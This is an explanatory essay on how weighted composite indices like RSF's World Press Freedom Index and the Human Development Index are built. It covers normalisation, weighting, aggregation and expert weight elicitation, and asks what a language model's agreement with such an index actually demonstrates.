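# What agreement with an expert-built weighted index shows about an AI model

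## How an expert index is built and how an AI model is scored against it

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score by a stated formula. A press freedom index, for example, might combine indicators of journalists' legal protection and physical safety. Governments, campaign groups and researchers publish composite indices for things that no single statistic captures, including democracy, competitiveness, sustainability and press freedom. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a widely used manual written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that counted more than 160 of them.

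In 2025 and 2026 researchers began using such indices to test large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). They ask a model to judge the same countries, then check how closely its judgements match the published scores of the index, called the reference index. A study may call the model accurate or aligned with experts if the match is close, and "misaligned" or biased if it is poor. Whether either description is justified depends on what went into the reference index.

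### The parts of an index

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index. Builders define the concept, select data, fill in missing values, study how the indicators vary together, normalise them, weight and aggregate them, test how far the result depends on those choices, go back to the data to see what drives each score, compare the index with other measures, and present it. Most disagreement about any given index concerns a few of these steps.

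The choice of indicators follows from the definition. According to the handbook, "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Its example is an innovation index that mixes research spending with the number of new products. Spending is an input and products are an output, so an index meant to measure how well a country innovates should include only the products.

Builders then gather the data. Some indicators are counts from records, such as patents or killings. Many concepts have no counts that are comparable across countries, so builders use surveys and expert ratings, which the handbook calls soft data.

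These numbers are in different units, so normalisation puts them on a common scale before they are added. A popular method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the data from each country's value and divides by the range, so the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If an indicator runs from 20 to 60, a country with a value of 40 gets 0.5. Adding one extreme country at 220 lowers that 0.5 to 0.1, although nothing in the first country has changed. Another method, standardisation, expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

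Normalisation can make the direction of a trend depend on the units of measurement. The handbook gives an example using an invented index of temperature and humidity that divides each value by the leading country's value. One country's score rises from 2003 to 2004 when temperatures are in Celsius but falls when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit, though both changes are well under a thousandth.

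Then the builders attach weights and add. With K indicators, where x1 to xK are a country's normalised values and w1 to wK are the weights, the usual formula is

I = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wKxK, with w1 + w2 + ... + wK = 1

and no weight below zero. Most indices set all the weights equal. That can look like declining to choose, but the handbook points out that equal weights are still weights: either the builders think all the indicators are worth the same, or they lack a basis for anything else and the equality disguises it. However builders arrive at their weights, the handbook regards them as "essentially value judgements".

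Builders also choose how to combine the indicators. If they add them, a high score on one makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. To reduce compensation, they can instead raise each indicator to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that scores 6 on all four. With equal weights, both get 6 under the linear formula. Under the geometric formula, with the same data and weights, the first country gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6.

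### The World Press Freedom Index of 2026

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an organisation that campaigns for press freedom, ranks 180 countries and territories every year by a score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The ranking began in 2002 and the present method in 2022, according to the Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*, a summary of the 2022 edition. RSF explains how it now calculates the score in its German-language notes on method, *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit*.

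RSF also starts by defining press freedom, as the ability of journalists to select, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their physical or mental safety. The five indicators closely follow the wording of that definition: political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and safety. Each gets a score from 0 to 100 and counts for a fifth of the total, so in the formula above, K is 5 and every weight is 0.2.

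Four of the five scores come entirely from a questionnaire. The safety score is based two-thirds on the questionnaire and one-third on a count of abuses against journalists. Within each indicator, every question and sub-question has equal weight.

RSF gives each indicator the same weight and divides that weight equally among the indicator's questions. Because some indicators have more questions than others, questions from different indicators can have different weights in the overall index. The political context has 35 questions and sub-questions, so each carries 20%/35, or about 0.57%, of the total. The sociocultural context has 22, so each carries about 0.91%. A change in an expert's answer about social pressure on reporters therefore moves a country's score about 1.6 times as far as an equally large change in an answer about political pressure.

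The number of questions also changes between editions. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues counted 117 in the 2024 edition (*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, 2025), and the 2026 edition has 124.

| Indicator | Questions, 2024 | Share of total per question, 2024 | Questions, 2026 | Share of total per question, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political context | 33 | 0.61% | 35 | 0.57% |
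| Legal framework | 25 | 0.80% | 26 | 0.77% |
| Economic context | 25 | 0.80% | 26 | 0.77% |
| Sociocultural context | 22 | 0.91% | 22 | 0.91% |
| Safety (questionnaire part) | 12 | 1.11% | 15 | 0.89% |

The weight of a safety question fell by a fifth in two years because RSF added three more safety questions. The change did not require anyone to decide that safety questions matter less.

The builder of an index has to choose whether to weight questions or indicators equally, because both can't be equal when some indicators contain more questions than others. If RSF gave all 124 questions the same weight, the political context would account for 28% of the questionnaire's total weight and the sociocultural context for 18%. The OECD handbook warns that weighting single variables equally gives more influence to the dimensions that contain more of them.

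The value judgements are explicit in RSF's count of abuses, which multiplies the number of abuses of each type by a coefficient. The coefficient is 100 for a murder, 50 for a kidnapping or disappearance, and from 25 for imprisonment of less than a year to 50 for more than ten years. It is 1 for an arrest, a physical attack, or the ransacking or closure of a newsroom. Four journalists jailed for a few months therefore weigh as much as one journalist murdered or a hundred newsrooms closed.

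RSF explains that it gives large coefficients to abuses that violate an inalienable right under Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, and that murder has the largest because it is irreversible. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on values, and an informed person could draw up a different scale. For example, RSF gives a permanent closure and a brief arrest the same coefficient of 1, but an editor in a country whose government shuts newspapers and seldom jails anyone might well rate the closure far higher.

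RSF first divides the weighted sum by the base-10 logarithm of the country's population. This adjusts only slightly for size. A country of 100 million people has a hundred times the population of a country of one million, but its divisor is only a third larger, 8 instead of 6. RSF then uses another function to convert the result into a score that is 100 when there were no abuses and approaches 0 as abuses increase.

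The abuse count makes up one-fifteenth of the index (a third of a fifth), so even with those coefficients, it can change a country's total by at most 6.7 points, about as much as seven sociocultural questions combined.

The abuse count can change a country's band on RSF's map, which colours countries by score. Suppose a country scores 70 for political context, 72 for legal framework, 50 for economic context and 74 for sociocultural context. The experts' answers on safety come to 84 and the abuse count to 60, so its safety score is (2/3 × 84) + (1/3 × 60) = 76. Its total is (70 + 72 + 50 + 74 + 76)/5 = 68.4, which is in the "problematic" band, from 55 to 70. With no recorded abuses and every other answer the same, the country would score 71.1 and move up into the "satisfactory" band. Newspapers report these bands more readily than the scores. DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism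 rises* (2026) opened with the finding that three in four countries were "problematic" or worse, meaning below 70.

### Where the experts come in

Experts can do at least four jobs in building an index like this one. They can choose the indicators, answer the questions about each country, set the weights, or review the finished scores. People call such an index an expert assessment, but it may use experts for only some of these jobs.

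RSF worked out its definition of press freedom with a panel of eight, five of them outside specialists in journalism and media (including one on RSF's board in Britain) and three of them RSF staff. Experts (journalists, researchers, academics and human rights defenders) also fill in the questionnaire, which is available in 25 languages. RSF explains its abuse coefficients and the shape of the function that converts them into a score, but it gives no argument for counting the five indicators equally. Equal weights may be sensible, but it would be a stretch to call them an expert finding.

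Freedom House, a US organisation that has also rated press freedom, used experts at the end of the process. Its ratings rested on 23 questions in three categories. Analysts, senior academic advisers and staff then reviewed the scores in seven regional meetings, followed by a comparison across regions. RSF makes a narrower late correction, updating a country's data if a war, a coup or a sudden wave of repression changes the situation between the end of the year and publication.

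Academics designed the index on the Safety of Journalists site, but most of its data do not come from experts. The index belongs to the Worlds of Journalism Study, a network of academics from 75 countries. It draws on a survey of 30,890 working journalists in 73 countries and on UNESCO's records of killings. The survey aims to represent the profession, so the researchers did not choose respondents as authorities on their country's press.

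When someone uses an index to test an AI model, "the model agrees with experts" is a claim about whichever of these jobs the experts did.

### Three measures of agreement

After a model has scored every country in a reference index, studies use three main measures of how close its scores are to those in the index.

The mean difference is the average, over all countries, of the model's score minus the index's score. Loaiza and colleagues call this quantity misalignment. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, prefer "difference" to "error" because nobody knows the true value. "Difference" is the more careful word, since a gap between a model and an index doesn't show which of them is wrong. The mean difference shows whether the model is harsher or milder than the index overall. Because positive and negative differences cancel, it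 can be zero even when the model's score is far from the index's for every country. Averaging the absolute differences prevents this cancelling but no longer shows the direction.

Correlation, in its usual form (Pearson's), measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. For n countries with index scores x and model scores y,

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / ((n − 1) × sx × sy)

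where sx and sy are the standard deviations. The result runs from −1 to 1. Each score enters the formula only as a distance from its own mean, relative to its own spread. Subtract 20 points from every score the model gives, or halve all the gaps between countries, and r stays exactly where it was. Weidmann and colleagues call it misleading to look at correlation alone for this reason: it cannot show whether a model and the experts agree that officials in some country steal public money "occasionally" or "often".

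Rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on order, without using the scores themselves. Spearman's version is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. If no two countries tie, and d is the difference between a country's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's version is the share of all pairs of countries that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite order. Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, but in between they give different numbers. The OECD handbook has an example with eight people ranked by height and by weight. Of the 28 possible pairs, 22 are in the same order, which makes Kendall's figure 0.57. Spearman's figure for the same eight people works out at 0.74. A Spearman figure from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a Kendall figure from another.

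Three invented models, scored on five invented countries, show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Index | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Country 2 | 75 | 55 | 45 | 54 |
| Country 3 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 53 |
| Country 4 | 45 | 25 | 75 | 52 |
| Country 5 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 51 |
| Mean difference | | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
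| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Model A has perfect correlations with the index but rates every country 20 points below it. Model B ranks the countries in reverse order, yet its mean difference from the index is zero. Model C's error is harder to notice. It has the right order and the right average, but it gives nearly the same score to a country that the index puts at 75 and one that it puts at 30.

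### What the model is asked to do

Researchers get the model's scores in three ways, and the index's weights have a different role in each.

A model can answer the index's own questionnaire. Loaiza and colleagues asked six models RSF's questions, country by country, and scored the answers by RSF's rules, leaving out the count of abuses. The models supplied only the answers, and the researchers combined them using RSF's weights, just as RSF does with the experts' answers. Agreement between the totals is therefore no evidence that each of the five indicators deserves a fifth of the weight, since a model's answers don't show how it would have weighted them.

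A model can also code the individual items that make up an index. V-Dem, a large project that measures democracy, asks several specialists to rate each country on questions whose answer options are described in words. Weidmann and colleagues gave two models the same questions, and Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer models. These comparisons cover only individual items and don't use V-Dem's rules for combining them into an index.

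The remaining method is to score the model's work with a weighted rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. The rubric scores a model's response much as an index scores a country. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts write the criteria for each task and give each one a nonzero whole number of points between −10 and 10. *MoReBench* (2025), on moral reasoning, uses a scale from −3 to +3. The weights directly affect the score, since a response that misses one criterion out of ten may lose a little or a lot, depending on how many points an expert gave that criterion.

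A model may also have learned a published index's scores during training. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that V-Dem's codes were public before developers trained the newer models, so a high correlation may partly reflect recall. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores for state and society with V-Dem's. It treats the result as agreement with an expert consensus that the models had probably trained on, and does not claim independent accuracy.

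A close match between a model and an index can therefore come from the model interpreting the facts as the experts did or from its having memorized the published scores. Totals can also agree when the component scores differ. The invented country's total would still be 68.4 if its political and economic scores were swapped. Each total depends on a definition, a list of indicators, a set of weights and a rule for adding up the scores, and the researchers may have built some of these into both the index and the model's score before the model answered any questions. The next question is which of these parts a match is evidence for.

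## What a weight in an index means

In most indices, doubling a component's weight doesn't make it matter twice as much, because of how the formula works. But if safety has a weight of 0.4 and the legal framework 0.2, most readers will conclude that the builders think safety matters twice as much. If a model's totals match such an index, that doesn't show that the model treats safety as twice as important.

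People use "weight" to mean three things. The first is a trade-off rate, which is how much of one indicator makes up for the loss of one unit of another while keeping the total unchanged. The second is a statement of importance, such as "safety matters more than the economic context". The third is effective influence, which is how much an indicator drives the differences between countries' final scores. *Step 5*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists both importance and trade-off as meanings of weighting. In a linear index, though, the number in the formula (the nominal weight) works only as a trade-off rate.

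### The trade-off rate

If a country loses one unit of indicator j, its total falls by wj. Each unit it gains on indicator i raises the total by wi, so it needs wj/wi units of i to restore its total. If wj is 0.4 and wi is 0.2, it needs two units. RSF weights its indicators equally, so the trade-off rate is one to one, and a country that loses ten points for safety and gains ten for economic context keeps the same press freedom score.

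These units are points on the normalised scales. To find the trade-off in years, dollars or killings, one also needs the range of each scale, which min-max normalisation divides by. One original unit of an indicator with range R is worth 1/R of a normalised point. One original unit of j therefore trades for

(wj/wi) × (Ri/Rj)

original units of i. Anyone who changes a range changes this rate, and the printed weights stay the same.

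An invented index gives life expectancy and average years of schooling a weight of 0.5 each. The schooling scale runs from 0 to 16 years. If the life expectancy scale runs from 40 to 80, one year of schooling makes up for 40/16 = 2.5 years of life expectancy. If the builders widen that scale to run from 20 to 84, it makes up for 64/16 = 4 years.

| | Life expectancy | Schooling | Total, life scale 40–80 | Total, life scale 20–84 |
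|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 70 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| Country Q | 61 | 11 | 0.606 | 0.664 |

Q has nine fewer years of life than P but three more years of schooling. At the first rate, those three years make up for only 7.5 years of life, so P is ahead. At the second, they make up for 12, so Q is ahead.

The order of P and Q changes between the two columns only because the ends of a scale were set differently. The importance of health is the same in both, so the weights do not express importance. An expert who says that health and schooling matter equally has not given the builders enough information to rank P and Q. The builders also need to know how many years of life the expert would give up for a year of schooling.

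### Influence on the final scores

An indicator's influence on the ranking depends on the data as well as the formula. If every country scores 50 on an indicator, it doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed measuring influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an index y and an indicator xi, it is

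Si = V(E(y | xi)) / V(y)

where V is the variance and E(y | xi) is the average index score among countries with a given value of the indicator. In practice they plotted the index against the indicator, fitted a smooth curve, and divided the variance of the curve's heights by the variance of the index. If Si is 0.8, then index scores vary 80% less, on average, among countries with the same value of the indicator than among all countries. When the curve is a straight line, Si is just the square of the ordinary correlation. The ratios for all the indicators can add up to more than 1, because two correlated indicators both get credit for the variation they share.

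Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one-third. Suppose first that the three are uncorrelated but that publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Then publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the final scores, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The 2011 version of the paper prints 1/63 for these two. Its own formula gives 1/9, and only with 1/9 do the shares add up to 1.)

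The dean can fix this by standardising the indicators, so that all three have the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the correlation ratios are 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. Professors who are good at teaching tend to be good at administration too, so they gain on both indicators. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the trade-off rate is still one to one.

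Real indices have both problems. Two examples from the six that Paruolo and colleagues examined are the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* and the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **University ranking, 2008** | | |
| Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 |
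| Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Teachers per student | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Citations per academic | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| **Human Development Index, 2009** | | |
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| School and university enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GDP per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the university ranking, employers' opinion has half the weight of the teacher-student ratio but about two and a half times its influence. This matters because the teacher-student ratio was the ranking's main measure of teaching. In the rival ranking from Shanghai, the weights are either 0.10 or 0.20, but the correlation ratios range only from 0.65 to 0.88.

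In the HDI, enrolment has a third of GDP's weight but nearly the same influence. Countries with high incomes also tend to have high life expectancy, adult literacy and school enrolment (the correlations between the four indicators run from 0.70 to 0.81), so each indicator ranks countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in such cases.

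To compare indices, they divided each indicator's weight and correlation ratio by those of the most heavily weighted indicator, then took the largest gap between the two results. A gap of 0 would mean that influence matched the weights. The gap was 0.36 for the Shanghai ranking, 0.42 for the *Times Higher* ranking and 0.63 for the 2009 HDI. It was only 0.07 for the 2010 HDI, which had three equally weighted parts with similar variances and correlations. The largest gap was 0.91, for the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its five parts each had a weight of two-sevenths, but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06, because some parts were negatively correlated with others.

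Paruolo and colleagues used a linear approximation to calculate which weights would have produced the influence the builders intended. For four of the five linear indices, some of these weights were negative, so a country would have lost points by improving on something the index was supposed to reward.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer search for weights that give each indicator its intended influence, without assuming straight-line relationships. The results depended on how strongly the indicators were correlated. The Water Retention Index, which rates how well land holds water, has five weakly correlated indicators. With equal weights, their shares of the total influence ranged from 10% to 31%. New weights between 0.10 and 0.29 brought every share to exactly 20%.

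The Resource Governance Index was much harder to repair. It rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining, and its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. Reporting had 30% of the influence and safeguards 28%, though reporting was supposed to have twice as much as safeguards. To give the components their intended influence, Becker and colleagues needed a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards. When they allowed no negative weights, the search put almost all the weight on reporting, which still had only 37% of the influence.

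None of this makes the original weights wrong. An indicator's correlation ratio includes the effects of everything correlated with it, so a high ratio doesn't show that the indicator itself changed any scores. Becker and colleagues separate out the part of the ratio due to correlation, which is the larger part for all four components of the Resource Governance Index. Builders who chose the weights as trade-off rates, and would defend them as such, don't need to change anything, but builders who present the weights as shares of influence have a problem.

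### A year of life for 51 cents

Few index builders defend their trade-off rates, and some seem not to have worked them out. The best-known case is the Human Development Index (HDI), which weights life expectancy, schooling and income equally. In 2010 UNDP switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean of these three components, so that a high score on one would make up less for a low score on another.

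Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for one year less of life expectancy in each country. The rate follows from the formula. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each component contributes the logarithm of its score. The life score is proportional to L − L0, where L is life expectancy and L0 is the bottom of the scale. The income score is proportional to ln(Y/Y0), because UNDP uses the logarithm of income Y, with Y0 as the bottom of that scale. An extra year of life then adds 1/(L − L0) to the sum, and an extra dollar adds 1/(Y × ln(Y/Y0)). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year of life in dollars:

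Y × ln(Y/Y0) / (L − L0)

The equal weights cancel out, so the value of a year of life depends only on the country's income and life expectancy and on the floor set for each. If income is 8% above its floor and life expectancy is 27 years above its own, a year of life is worth just under 0.3% of income. If income is 300 times its floor and life expectancy is 60 years above its own, a year is worth 9.5%. Under the old arithmetic mean, a year was worth the same percentage of income in every country.

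Ravallion's figures for actual countries show the same pattern. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, a year of life was worth $0.51, less than 0.3% of income per person. It was worth $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest income was 460 times the lowest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would have increased the country's HDI.

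Ravallion also found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. UNDP presumably did not intend this, since the reform was meant to stop income from making up for bad health.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the HDI, rejected the whole calculation. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010) argues that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not welfare, so interpreting its trade-offs as the value of anything is a mistake. The large differences between countries reflect how little extra income adds to capabilities where people are already rich.

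Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could not reasonably call them irrelevant. That seems right. Calling the total "capabilities" only turns the trade-off into the claim that 52 cents a year adds more to the capabilities of people in Zimbabwe than a year of life does, which is no easier to believe.

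Fleurbaey (2018) gives a better defence in *On Human Development Indicators*, a later discussion paper for UNDP. It argues that a year of life should add more to a country's score where living conditions are better, since anybody would rather spend an extra year in comfort than in poverty. This doesn't mean that saving lives in Italy should come before saving lives in Zimbabwe, because priorities between countries also depend on how much to favour the worse off, and UNDP's list of scores doesn't include that judgement.

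Fleurbaey's argument answers the complaint that the index values poor people's lives less than rich people's. It does much less to justify the 51 cents, because in that exchange the same people gain the money and lose the year. The figure is so low because Zimbabwe's income was close to the floor. When scores are multiplied, a tiny gain in a score near zero greatly raises the total. Fleurbaey accepts that an index's builder must either give very strong arguments for where the zero is set or check that the conclusions don't depend on it.

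To repair the trade-offs, Ravallion proposed an alternative formula that generalises the old HDI. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, an article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI produced more sensible rankings.

### Adding, multiplying and voting

UNDP's reform changed the trade-offs by changing the aggregation rule, which is how the index combines its indicators. The same weights can therefore mean different things under different rules. For example, an index might score two invented countries with weights of 0.4 for safety, 0.3 for law and 0.3 for economy.

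| | Safety (0.4) | Law (0.3) | Economy (0.3) | Linear total | Geometric total | Weight of the indicators on which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 90 | 90 | 62 | 49.3 | 0.6 |
| Country B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.4 |

Under the linear rule, A ranks ahead because its good scores on law and economy make up for its terrible score on safety. A point of safety is always worth 1.33 points of law, the ratio of their weights (0.4/0.3).

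Under the geometric rule, B is ahead. The trade-off rate is now (wj/wi) × (xi/xj), so it depends on the country's current scores. In B a point of safety is still worth 1.33 points of law, but in A it is worth (0.4/0.3) × (90/20) = 6. A gain on one score can still make up for a loss on another, but the lower the weak score, the larger the gain needed. Here too, the ratio of the weights is a trade-off rate and not a measure of importance, but it now applies to percentage changes. A 1% fall in safety needs a rise of about 1.33% in law to offset it.

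The last column is for a rule without trade-off rates. In *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*, Munda and Nardo (2009) used voting theory to build an index in which a large lead on one indicator cannot make up for a deficit on another. The rule compares countries two at a time. For each indicator, the country that scores higher receives votes equal to the indicator's weight. With more than two countries, the rule picks the overall ranking with the most votes in its favor, counted over all the pairs.

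A wins this vote by 0.6 to 0.4. The size of a lead makes no difference, so A would still win with a safety score of 0. It would also still win if its scores for law and economy were 61 instead of 90, although its linear total would then be only 44.6. A "non-compensatory" rule may therefore not penalize a disastrous score, which is worth checking before using one.

For the same reason, importance weights fit this rule but not the other two. A statement such as "safety matters more than law" doesn't include units, a number of points or a starting level, and the voting rule doesn't need them. If one country leads on safety, another leads on law, and nothing else separates them, the country that leads on safety wins. Changing the ends of a scale has no effect, because the order of the countries on each indicator stays the same. In the earlier example of life expectancy and schooling, a weight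 of 0.6 on life expectancy would put P ahead of Q on either scale. Paruolo and colleagues also recommend rules of this kind to builders who want their weights to express importance. Even under this rule, importance is not the same as influence, because two indicators that nearly always put the same countries ahead act almost like a single indicator with their combined weight.

The rule has serious drawbacks. It ignores the difference between a narrow lead and an enormous one, which is most of what people want to know about an indicator such as the number of journalists killed. It produces a ranking but no scores, so a map could not be coloured by score band. Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose three indicators of equal weight rank three countries in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B by two indicators to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so three different rankings tie for the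 most votes.

Most builders stay with the linear rule, which is simple and gives every country a score. That would be fine if they asked experts for trade-off rates. But Paruolo and colleagues complain that builders ask people for weights as if these measured importance, even though the builders know that weights in a linear index don't measure it.

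## How weights are obtained from experts

Weight elicitation means getting weights from people's judgements. It can take a few minutes with a form or two days of meetings. Some methods come closer than others to asking experts about trade-offs, and the weights depend on the method as well as on the experts.

### Equal weights and budget allocation

Most builders skip elicitation and weight everything equally. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018), in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, list the usual reasons given for this: equal weights are simple, no theory supports anything else, the decision makers can't agree, the data are too thin, or equal weights are objective. The last reason is the weakest, because builders still have to choose what to weight equally, as RSF did when it chose indicators over questions. Disagreement is a better reason, but equal weights are then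 a compromise and don't show that the components are equally important.

Budget allocation is the simplest way to get weights from experts. Each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the builders average the results, sometimes after several rounds. In an example from the Joint Research Centre's training slides (JRC, 2019), one expert gives 40 points to environment and 30 each to fairness and efficiency. The slides recommend the method for at most eight to ten indicators. With more than that, people struggle to keep their answers consistent.

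The OECD handbook recommends getting the weights for a biodiversity index from people who know biodiversity as a whole, not from ornithologists. For the top level of a sustainability index, which weighs the economy against society and the environment, it recommends asking ordinary voters, because the choice is political. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever governments are neglecting, so that the weights measure urgency.

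A form like this doesn't specify units, so an expert who gives the environment 40 points may not know whether its scale runs from clean air to slight haze or to poisonous air.

### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, an expert compares indicators two at a time instead of weighting them all at once. For each pair, the expert says which indicator is more important and rates the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If an expert rates A over B at 3, A over C at 5 and B over C at 2, the builders put these ratings in a matrix and fill the other half with their reciprocals, so B over A is 1/3.

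| | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Column total | 1.53 | 4.5 | 8 | |

To get the weights, they divide each matrix entry by its column total and average across each row. For A, this gives 0.652, 0.667 and 0.625, which average 0.648. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights here to two decimals.

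The answers don't quite fit together. If A is three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, but the expert said five. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives 1.949 for A, which is 3.008 times A's weight. The average of this multiple over all the rows, called λmax, is 3.004. For n indicators and perfectly consistent answers it would be exactly n. The ratio is then

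CR = [(λmax − n)/(n − 1)] / RI

where RI, the random index, is the average value of the part in square brackets for matrices filled with random answers. For three indicators RI is 0.58, so the ratio is about 0.003. The usual rule is to accept anything below 0.1. If the expert had instead called C twice as important as A, the ratio would be 0.63, and the builders should ask again.

A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the weights are right. If the expert reversed all three answers, the weights would become 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58, but the ratio would stay the same. Someone who answered 1 to every question without reading it would get a ratio of zero, the best possible.

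The check also takes time, because AHP requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n indicators, although n − 1 would be enough to determine the weights. With eight indicators, an expert makes 28 comparisons instead of seven.

AHP also has the problem that Paruolo and colleagues criticized. The OECD handbook treats AHP weights as trade-off rates, but experts say only which indicator is more important and by how much, without specifying units or ranges.

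### Swing weighting and choice experiments

In swing weighting, experts judge how much it matters to move each indicator from the bottom to the top of its scale. An expert on press freedom, for example, imagines a country with the lowest possible score on every indicator and chooses the one they would most want to raise to the top. If the expert chooses safety, that change (the swing) gets 100 points. The expert then rates the other swings against it. If raising the legal framework from bottom to top is worth 60% as much, and the economic context 40%, those swings get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are trade-off rates between the normalised scales, as the linear formula requires.

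If the range changes, the weights have to change too. Suppose the builders drop the most dangerous countries, so the safety scale covers only half its old range. If each step on the scale matters equally, the swing on safety is now worth 50, and the weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

In a choice experiment, people choose between whole cases without stating any weights. They might compare a country that scores 60 for safety and 70 for law with one that scores 70 for safety and 55 for law. Once many people have made many such choices, analysts fit a model that predicts the choices from the scores. If a point of safety adds 0.08 to a country's appeal and a point of law adds 0.04, one point of safety is worth two of law, and the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The OECD handbook covers this approach under conjoint analysis, a technique from market research. The approach needs a large sample, and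 the results depend on how the researchers frame the choices.

Even here, "importance" can be calculated in more than one way. Greco and colleagues describe another common method, which divides the range of each indicator's contribution by the sum of the ranges. Suppose the countries in the experiment scored from 60 to 70 on safety and from 30 to 70 on law. Safety's contribution would then vary by 0.8 and law's by 1.6, so their importances would be 0.33 and 0.67. The same choices can therefore make safety either twice or half as important as law, depending on the calculation.

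### Whether the methods agree

The weights experts give can depend on the method used to elicit them, which suggests that experts don't have fixed weights in mind. Greco and colleagues describe a 2005 test in which Saisana and colleagues interviewed 20 experts about the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, which compares countries' technology. The experts weighted the indicators using both budget allocation and AHP, and in most cases the weights differed between the two methods.

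The OECD handbook prints a set of weights for the same index under each method.

| Indicator | Equal weights | Budget allocation | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Royalties | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Internet | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Technology exports | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Telephones | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Electricity | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Schooling | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
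| University | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Both methods give exports, schooling and university the highest weights, so the experts weren't answering at random. But telephones get twice as much weight under budget allocation as under AHP. The largest weight is three times the smallest under budget allocation and five times the smallest under AHP.

That narrower spread may come from equalising bias, the tendency of people dividing up points to start from an even split and adjust too little. It is unclear from the table whether that happened here, because AHP's scale of 1 to 9 may also exaggerate small differences.

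Another well-known distortion is range neglect, where people set a weight without considering how much the options differ. Someone comparing job offers may say that salary matters most whether the offers differ by $500 or by $50,000, though a $500 difference should hardly affect the choice. Swing weighting guards against this only if the experts picture both ends of each scale. In the press freedom example, an expert who kept safety at 0.5 after its range halved would double the value of each step on that scale relative to the other indicators.

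Weights also depend on how finely the builders divide a subject. If an expert would give safety 30 points out of 100, physical attacks, detention and online harassment should get 30 between them if they are listed separately. People tend to give the parts more in total than they would give the whole, so a builder can raise the weight of a subject by splitting it into more parts.

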